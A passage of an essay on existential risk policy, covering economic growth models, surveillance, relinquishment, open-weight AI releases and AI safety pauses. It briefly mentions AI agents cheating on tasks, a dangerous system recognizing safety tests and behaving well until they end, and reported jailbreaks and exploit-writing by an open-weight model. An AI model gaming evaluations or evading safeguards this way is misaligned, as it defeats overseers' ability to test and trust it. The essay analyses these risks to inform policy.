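Certain Failure looks like the weakest premise, though the argument can survive without it. Suppose that failure is certain without safety measures, and that with them it becomes less likely but ten times as harmful. The measures then do more harm than good on average if the chance of failure is still above 10 per cent. So the uncertainty of failure undermines the argument only if safety measures reduce the probability of failure by a larger factor than they increase the harm.

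The argument is weaker for extinction, because the harm can't keep growing tenfold once AI is powerful enough to kill everyone. Cappelen and colleagues mention fates that could be worse, such as permanent enslavement, but they concede in a footnote that if there is a maximum level of damage, the argument applies only until a failure could cause it. After that point, anything that makes a failure less likely is worth having. Before that point, a small failure could be a useful warning of the kind Manheim had in mind, but only if people act on it.

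### Whether richer societies buy safety

The danger from technology might eventually fall if people become rich enough to spend more on safety. The economist Charles Jones has modelled growth as a form of Russian roulette, in which each new technology may bring disaster. As people get richer, additional consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they have reason to move resources from growth to safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that in the more sophisticated version of Jones's 2016 model, growth is less valuable than safety and competes with it for inventors, but isn't bad in itself.

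Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, go further and argue that faster growth usually makes long-term survival more likely. Their central equation is

δ = k × Aᵅ × xᵝ

where δ is the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe and k is a constant. A is the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume if they spent nothing on safety. The share they actually consume is x, and they give up the rest to reduce the risk, for example by monitoring for pandemics or banning dangerous production methods. The exponent α sets how quickly risk rises with technology, and β sets how strongly it falls when people consume a smaller share.

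In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything, the risk also doubles. If they keep their consumption at its old level, x falls to 1/2 and the risk becomes 2 × (1/2)², or half of what it was. The risk can fall without a cut in consumption only because β is larger than α. Otherwise, people could reduce the risk only by consuming less than before.

A poor society will accept more risk because extra consumption greatly improves people's lives. A rich society gains less from consuming more and has a more valuable future to lose, so it spends a larger share on safety. The yearly risk therefore rises and then falls, like pollution in some models of economic development. Whether it falls fast enough for humanity to survive depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. Humanity has a chance of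 surviving indefinitely if γ is above 1, but catastrophe is eventually certain if it is 1 or less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a typical estimate in economics.

Faster growth then shortens the time people spend at each dangerous level of technology, and the prospect of a richer future makes it worth spending more on safety now. But the benefit is small in the simulation. With a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent today and about a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival, jumping forward by ten years of growth raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. A modest error in the assumptions could easily outweigh this gain.

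### When policy does not keep up

One assumption is that governments choose the best level of safety for each level of technology. In slides from 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety policy improves on a fixed schedule. The yearly risk is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x shrinks over time t as 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the yearly risks add up to 2, and the chance of survival is e⁻², or about 14 per cent. If it grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the total has no limit and catastrophe is certain, because policy doesn't speed up with technology. Nielsen's worry about slow institutions is very similar.

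The model also has a single planner deciding for everyone. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an earlier version, one participant objected that fear of conquest can make countries spend on dangerous technology however rich they are. This seems right, because two rivals will use their wealth to buy safety only if neither expects to lose by doing so. The United States, for example, was far richer than most countries when it carried out the Castle Bravo nuclear test. Faster growth could also help a rival catch up, which might make a race safer or more dangerous in Stafford and colleagues' model.

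The effect of faster growth also depends on the type of risk. State risk comes from having a technology, such as nuclear weapons, and accumulates every year. Transition risk comes from introducing a new one. If ten risky experiments have to happen at some point, and each is equally dangerous whenever it happens, doing them sooner doesn't change their total risk. But if doing several at once makes each more dangerous, faster growth increases transition risk. There may then be a limit to how fast growth should be, but the safest rate is still above zero as long as there is any state risk, according to the newer version of the paper, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). Trammell and Aschenbrenner add in their December 2025 abstract that the safest rate "may easily be high".

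This is still a good argument against stopping all technological progress forever, because a world that froze its technology today would keep its nuclear weapons, and the yearly risk from them would accumulate. It isn't an argument against a temporary pause, or against slowing one dangerous technology while the rest continue. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves say that speeding up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering viruses may reduce the risk more than speeding up or slowing down everything.

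For the same reason, their result does little to show whether companies should develop AI faster. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies the distinction between state and transition risk to AI research. Slower progress means living with each dangerous system for longer, but it also gives safety researchers more time before the next one arrives. Which effect is larger depends on how dangerous each system is and how much researchers learn in the extra time. The paper's reference scenario assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, which would fall to 50 per cent if researchers learned enough to halve the risk at every stage.

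People may also learn of the danger too late. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that if an AI system's values become fixed before anyone realizes that growth is increasing the danger, nobody may take the necessary precautions. A society could then be rich enough to buy safety but no longer able to. The paper's abstract nevertheless concludes that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in alignment research. That conclusion fits the growth models, in which safety spending directly lowers the risk, but those models leave out the possibility that developers use the improvement to build something more dangerous.

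## What each view implies for policy

A society that can afford to invest in safety still has to choose which measures to fund. If the error view is right, most of the money should go to finding and correcting mistakes, and people can keep nearly everything they have invented. If the capability view is right, governments or developers also have to limit what people can do with technology that works as intended. These limits range from changing only the order in which technologies are developed to keeping everyone on Earth under constant surveillance.

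### Measures that correct mistakes

The error view mostly calls for measures that aviation and medicine already use.

| Measure | Mistake it can correct | A case where it could help, or might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | A fault the makers don't know about | AI agents that cheat on ordinary tasks |
| Safety standards | Leaving out a known safeguard to keep up with rivals | The Uber car's emergency brake |
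| Liability | Ignoring harm to people other than customers | Companies that kept making CFCs after 1974 |
| Incident reporting | Repeating a failure that somebody else has already had | The near miss at Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island |
| Outside review | Relying on a convenient assumption | The fallout forecast for Castle Bravo |
| Pausing until people understand the hazard | Going ahead with an unfinished safety calculation | Bostrom's imaginary "Castle Bravissimo" |

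Testing finds common faults quickly but is poor at ruling out rare ones. If a system completes n independent trials without failing, its makers can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be 1 per cent, and ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about 3 million trials.

Liability has a similar weakness with very large disasters. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a yearly risk of one in a thousand of doing $10 trillion of damage. The average harm is $10 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own average loss is only $100 million. If it cared only about money, it would spend no more than that on prevention. One remedy is to charge companies before anything goes wrong. Nielsen suggests an "AI danger tax", similar to a carbon tax, though somebody would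 have to estimate the harms in advance. The tax would also be hard to collect from an anonymous group that gives its software away.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts conducted in late 2025. The experts thought that users and the public were most exposed to AI risks, but that developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies were most responsible for reducing them. In other dangerous industries, as the paper notes, compulsory standards and liability give the responsible parties a reason to act, but such arrangements barely exist for AI.

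The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With no new safety measures, they put it at 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks and about 17 per cent for misalignment. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures, the figures fell to 12 and 9 per cent. Both risks fell by a little under half, so the experts apparently didn't expect the measures to work much better against mistakes than against deliberate harm. But each expert had to imagine the measures, and some may have included limits on access as well as better testing. The threshold for a catastrophe was also far below extinction.

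None of the six measures in the table stops a person who means to do harm. Testers check that a product does what its user wants, even though the user may be an attacker. Liability deters people who have something to lose, but not the few who would accept a greater loss to destroy civilization. Attackers don't report their accidents or invite outside reviewers, and they can use whatever other people learn about a hazard during a pause. A developer can test how much a product would help an attacker, but to act on the result it has to withhold some or all of the product from somebody, which limits a capability rather than correcting a mistake.

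### Choosing what to invent first

Giving defenders the best hacking models first is one use of differential technology development, a principle that Bostrom first stated in 2002. Getting protective technology first can help even if people will eventually invent everything they can, because a vaccine that arrives before a virus does far more good than one that arrives after. Bostrom would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, since slightly cheaper nuclear power is not worth an easier route to a bomb. He would encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks and better detection of secret weapons programmes.

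Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related philosophy in 2023 called "d/acc", where "acc" is short for acceleration and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or differential. Buterin wants technology to advance quickly and is uneasy about arguments for slowing it down. But he thinks the profit motive alone won't lead people to the safest inventions, and he distrusts plans that rely on a small group using great power wisely. He thinks free societies do best where defence is easy, and gives the example of Switzerland, which is easy to trade with and hard to invade. The approach also has a practical attraction, because engineers are given something to build rather than only being told to stop.

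Nielsen admires d/acc but doubts it is enough. Companies earn too little from protecting the public, and neither Buterin nor Bostrom explains how to change this. The makers of Covid-19 vaccines, for example, kept almost none of the value they created. It can also be hard to say which technologies are defensive, because many countries with nuclear weapons describe them as purely for defence.

A more serious problem is that there may be no defence against some dangers. If cheap "recipes for ruin" exist, Nielsen thinks the only sensible protection may be for people never to learn them. Differential development also depends on recognizing a dangerous technology early. In 1930 an inventor following the principle would probably have chosen CFCs, because they seemed safer than the refrigerants they replaced.

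Outbreak monitoring is the easiest of the capability view's policies to defend. Even if a government is wrong about the risk from engineered viruses, monitoring will still help it catch natural epidemics sooner.

### Controlling materials and access

When people already know how to do something dangerous, governments can try to control what they need to do it. Control of uranium and plutonium has worked fairly well. The closest equivalent in biology is synthetic DNA, which laboratories often buy from specialized companies. These companies can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. Bostrom would go further and have a few closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA, so that nobody could buy a machine and make it at home. He also suggests licensing amateur biologists.

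Screening orders for synthetic DNA puts very little burden on honest scientists. But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, so screening protects people much better if it is compulsory everywhere. Software that checks for known pathogens may also miss a newly designed one.

For AI, the scarce material is computing power. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been renting access abroad to chips they could not import. The rule limits who can train powerful models but has much less effect on who can use them, because anyone can copy a model once its developer has released the weights. It may also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, and it concentrates control of the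 most powerful AI.

Access controls only work while something necessary is scarce, so they would have been useless against Bostrom's home-made nuclear bombs.

### Watching everyone

Bostrom argues that if anyone could destroy a city with common materials, a government could prevent attacks only by noticing the preparations. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record constantly. Software blurs intimate body parts and looks for suspicious activity. If it finds any, an official watches the recording and can speak to the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough other sensors.

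Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world output if it cost about $140 per person per year. The $140 is a price he thinks falling costs might soon make possible, not an estimate of the cost when he was writing. At that price, monitoring 8 billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system might even save money, because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes.

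Errors could be a bigger obstacle than cost. Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are planning mass destruction, and that in a given year the software flags 99.9 per cent of them and only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would miss 8 plotters and flag about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for each real plotter. Officials could clear most of the innocent people by watching the recordings, but missing 8 plotters would be far too many if one attacker could end civilization.

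Bostrom suggests that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. A frightened society's willingness to go that far is one reason a surveillance system would be dangerous. Bostrom acknowledges that it could also protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority suppress unusual ways of life, and make people guarded and conventional. He does not judge whether the benefits would outweigh these harms, and claims only that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives people one more reason to want such a system.

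A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might be an existential catastrophe, because humanity could permanently lose most of its potential. Surveillance could therefore reduce one existential risk while increasing another. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a cheap weapon will destroy civilization, and surveillance would prevent this four times out of five, lowering the risk by 8 percentage points. If permanent tyranny would be equally bad, surveillance is worth having only if it raises the chance of tyranny by less than 8 points. Nobody knows either number, but the danger of tyranny is easier to believe in, because governments have often abused surveillance and no invention has yet destroyed civilization.

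AI could make abuse of power worse. Dictators have always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers who might refuse to fire and officials who can read only so many letters. Buterin fears that AI could do these people's work, letting a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, control a whole country.

Nielsen is also horrified by such a system, but asks whether people could design what he calls "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing freedoms at least as good as today's. By "provable" he means very strong safeguards, not a mathematical proof. He finds it encouraging that Apple has more information about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about most of its targets, yet rarely seems to use it to hurt anyone. He also thinks there is plenty of room for improvement, because past surveillance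 agencies mostly lacked outside oversight and competition, and rarely divided the work among groups with different motives.

It is a hopeful idea, but Nielsen hasn't yet worked out a design. Courts, competitors and elected governments also constrain Apple, and a state with total surveillance might weaken all three. Any guarantee would have to survive a change of government, since a new leader could replace the software and the people who oversee it.

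Bostrom thinks waiting until a threat appears is also risky, because such a system would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery could spread within days. He considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, but concedes that even this would make oppression more likely, since a would-be dictator would only need to switch it on.

### Governing the whole world

A government that perfectly controls its own citizens could still attack another country. Bostrom notes that better social control may have made wars bloodier by helping modern states tax, conscript and persuade their people. If the danger comes from states, he thinks the world needs a global authority that can settle the highest-stakes disputes. In his "safe first strike" scenario, this authority could order every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check, or it could keep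 a few weapons itself to deter cheating.

The authority might also have to force states to monitor their citizens. Bostrom argues that if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a country that refused surveillance to protect privacy would endanger everyone else, like a failed state that shelters pirates. This conclusion is uncomfortable because people who wanted to live in a free country would have nowhere to move.

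A global tyranny would be worse than a national one for the same reason. Dictatorships have often fallen partly because other countries defeated them, competed with them or sheltered their opponents. A world government captured by a bad ideology would face none of these pressures, and Bostrom calls it a single point of failure. He limits his argument to an authority that deals only with the gravest dangers, but even that would need overwhelming force, and it might extend its power to other matters. He adds that one dominant superpower could, in theory, fill this role.

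States show little sign of agreeing to any of this. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger. According to Bostrom, they could have reduced that danger and saved more than $10 trillion by getting rid of most of their weapons. Decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

### Giving up a technology

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known case for giving up dangerous technologies altogether. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) he warned about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which is building machines on the scale of molecules. Unlike bombs, which explode only once, all three might produce machines or organisms that copy themselves. He also thought these technologies would need no rare materials or large factories, so small groups could use them once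 they had the knowledge.

Joy rejected defensive shields because a missile shield would let some missiles through, and a proposed shield of tiny machines to protect living things might malfunction and attack them. "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment," he wrote, by which he meant limiting the development of certain technologies and even the pursuit of some knowledge. Scientists would take an oath similar to a doctor's, and inspectors would check laboratories and computer networks.

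Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, replied that Joy had overlooked the society around the technology. In 1974, experts predicted about 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but by 2001 there were only around 100. Genetically modified food had also seemed unstoppable until protesters, regulators and shoppers resisted it. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified maize, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the maize contaminated other crops. Brown and Duguid thought that institutions could slow a dangerous technology in similar ways, and that people should invent new institutions where the old ones fail. They also warned that exaggerated fears do harm. Thomas Malthus's mistaken prediction that population would outgrow the food supply helped justify the harsh treatment of the poor in nineteenth-century Britain.

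Their history is sound, but part of their argument is badly dated. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language skills of a five-year-old, and cited a conference in 2000 at which robotics experts rated the possibility of robots displacing people at zero out of five. Language models have since made the first judgement look badly wrong.

Their examples also work best for products that need customers, since shoppers can refuse modified maize but can't boycott a terrorist's virus. Public opposition slowed the construction of nuclear power plants much more than it slowed nuclear weapons. Joy had the opposite problem, because he dismissed all defences together, even though some, such as masks and software patches, are far less dangerous than the threats they protect against.

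The record of restraint is mixed. Joy's favourite example is the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The reasoning was that such weapons take great effort to develop but are easy to copy, so by developing them the United States would create a threat to itself. A treaty banning them followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, and the treaty provided no inspectors who might have discovered it.

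The Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear work also failed. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom Joy quotes, thinks Bernard Baruch doomed it by adding conventional sanctions. Rhodes also thinks Stalin would almost certainly have rejected it anyway. Even the scientists who built the first atomic bomb found it hard to stop. Many had joined the project because they feared Hitler would get one first, but the work continued after Germany surrendered.

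Restraint has worked better with ordinary products. Nielsen points out that people have given up or restricted CFCs, asbestos and the pesticide DDT, even where large industries depended on them. In these cases scientists could demonstrate the harm, and substitutes were often available. The same conditions help explain why scientists may keep their agreement not to create mirror life.

Giving up a technology seems to work when people lose little by it or can see whether others are cheating. Neither is true of advanced AI or much of biotechnology, which have huge commercial value and no clear line between peaceful and military work. Joy admits that checking compliance would therefore mean some loss of privacy. A worldwide ban on general AI would need far more intrusive inspection than a ban on a single weapon, so giving up a technology may bring back some of the dangers of surveillance.

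### Releasing open-weight models

The two views conflict on whether a developer should publish the weights of a powerful AI model. The error view supports publishing, because outsiders who can examine the model will find faults that its developer missed, and the next version can be better. The capability view supports withholding the weights, because publishing gives many more people a tool that they can misuse and that nobody can take back.

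A developer that keeps its weights private gains only a short delay before somebody else publishes a similar model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay by finding the day a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, lists several similar estimates in *Open-weight models*, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* describes one of them in more detail.

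| Ability | How far open-weight models were behind | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General, best model | 93 days on 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| General, best American model | 177 days on 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| General, average | 4 months between January and May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months in October 2026 | Barry |

The exact lag between open and closed models depends on which models are compared. Participants in the LessWrong discussion *how far behind are open models* matched one open model from April 2026 with some closed models about five months older and others eight or nine months older. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

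How people use the delay matters more than how long it lasts. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that defenders who got early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By September, GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model with strong hacking abilities, was available to everyone. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. Anthropic sells a closed rival, so it has an interest in this comparison, but the American government's AI testing centre also studied GLM-5.3 and found it the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations.

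Publishing a security fix can help attackers until users receive it. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox security fixes before the update reaches users. As Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, GLM-5.3 worked backwards from such fixes to the flaws they repaired. It produced working attacks on six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. Loading a web page could have been enough for an attacker to steal a user's files and saved passwords. Mozilla could shorten the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it without giving up anything useful.

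Six months may be enough to repair a lot of software, but it is not enough to develop a vaccine and give it to most of the world. The case for withholding weights is therefore stronger for a model that could help many people make a pandemic virus. The first developer to publish such a model would do lasting harm, and the others could do little by holding back unless they all did so. The US chip rule might lengthen the delay. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model in Raschka's comparison, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to American chips abroad, according to unnamed sources quoted by The Business Times in November 2026.

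Withholding every powerful model would also have a drawback by Buterin's standards, because a few companies and governments would control the technology. A more defensible rule would be to publish models by default and withhold those that give many people a new way to kill on a large scale. Filtering hazardous biology out of the training data might then let developers publish some models they would otherwise have to withhold.

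### Funding alignment research

If misaligned AI is the main danger, alignment research is an obvious thing to fund. But Nielsen thinks how much power a system confers matters more than whether it has an operator or operates itself.

That goes too far. Most operators don't want to end the world, and other people can negotiate with them, threaten them or remove them from power. None of that may be possible with a superintelligence that pursues its own goal. The capability view's policies also partly depend on alignment. A company can't enforce limits on who uses a system if the system ignores instructions, and nobody should trust an AI to guard a power grid that it might attack.

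Companies already pay for the kinds of safety that sell, so public money and charitable donations would add more by funding safety research that customers don't demand, such as how to detect hidden misbehaviour or make a system refuse to help its owner seize power. Some of the money should also go to defences that work whoever controls the AI, such as cleaner indoor air. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues thought AI was somewhat more likely to cause a catastrophe through weapons and cyberattacks than through misalignment, which is a reason not to spend everything on alignment.

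### Ending a pause

Suppose a developer pauses work on a powerful system until it passes a set of safety tests, and it does. On the error view, the pause has worked if the tests are good. Passing is stronger evidence of safety when fewer dangerous systems would also have passed.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the system is dangerous, and that 95 per cent of safe systems pass the tests. If 30 per cent of dangerous systems also pass, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 7 per cent. But a dangerous system might recognize the tests and behave well until they are over. If 90 per cent of dangerous systems pass, the chance falls only to about 19 per cent, and the developer learns almost nothing from the pause.

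Someone who holds the capability view might want the pause to continue even if the tests were perfect, because a system that does what its users want could help some of them make a virus. On this view, the pause should end only when people could withstand the system's worst likely use, which depends on vaccines, patches and laws as well as on the system itself. People may never meet this condition, and a permanent pause would leave them without whatever protection the system could provide, such as faster vaccine development.

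Bostrom observes that one developer's caution does little good if careless developers go ahead. Open-weight models are only about three months behind the leading ones, so if a developer pauses alone for a year, someone else will probably publish something similar first. A short pause by one company can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time. A long pause needs an agreement among the leading developers, a way to check that they are keeping it, and a decision in advance about what would end the pause.

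### Measures that make sense on both views

Most current measures fit one view better than the other. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

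| Measure | Help against mistakes | Help against harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | Outside testers may find faults, and alerts may stop others from repeating them | Alerts could warn of attacks, but nothing limits who gets a dangerous system |
| US chip rule | Very little, though slower rivals may leave more time for testing | Slows some developers, but can't recall models they have already published |
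| Releasing hacking models to defenders first | Gives developers time to find faults in the model | Gives defenders a head start of some months |
| 1972 biological weapons treaty | Fewer weapons laboratories, so fewer accidents | Bans state programmes, but has no inspectors to find secret ones |

A few measures would be worth having whichever view is right. Clean indoor air and early detection of outbreaks protect people from a virus whether it escaped from a laboratory by accident or a terrorist released it. Faster software updates protect them from careless agents as well as criminals. One outside testing programme could measure both how often an AI system disobeys and how much it would help someone make a weapon. Developers also have reason to protect their models' weights from theft, since a thief could misuse the model and would probably skip the safety work. Screening DNA orders can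 catch a careless researcher who orders something dangerous without realizing it, as well as someone who intends harm.

These measures are fairly cheap, and people could change or abandon any of them if they turned out badly. Universal surveillance or a world government would be much harder to undo, because those in charge could prevent anyone from undoing it. Von Neumann expected no cure for the dangers of progress and recommended "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". The reversible measures fit that advice. But the advice would fail if a cheap weapon that nobody could defend against appeared suddenly. Bostrom designed his proposals for that case, and nobody can yet say how likely it is.
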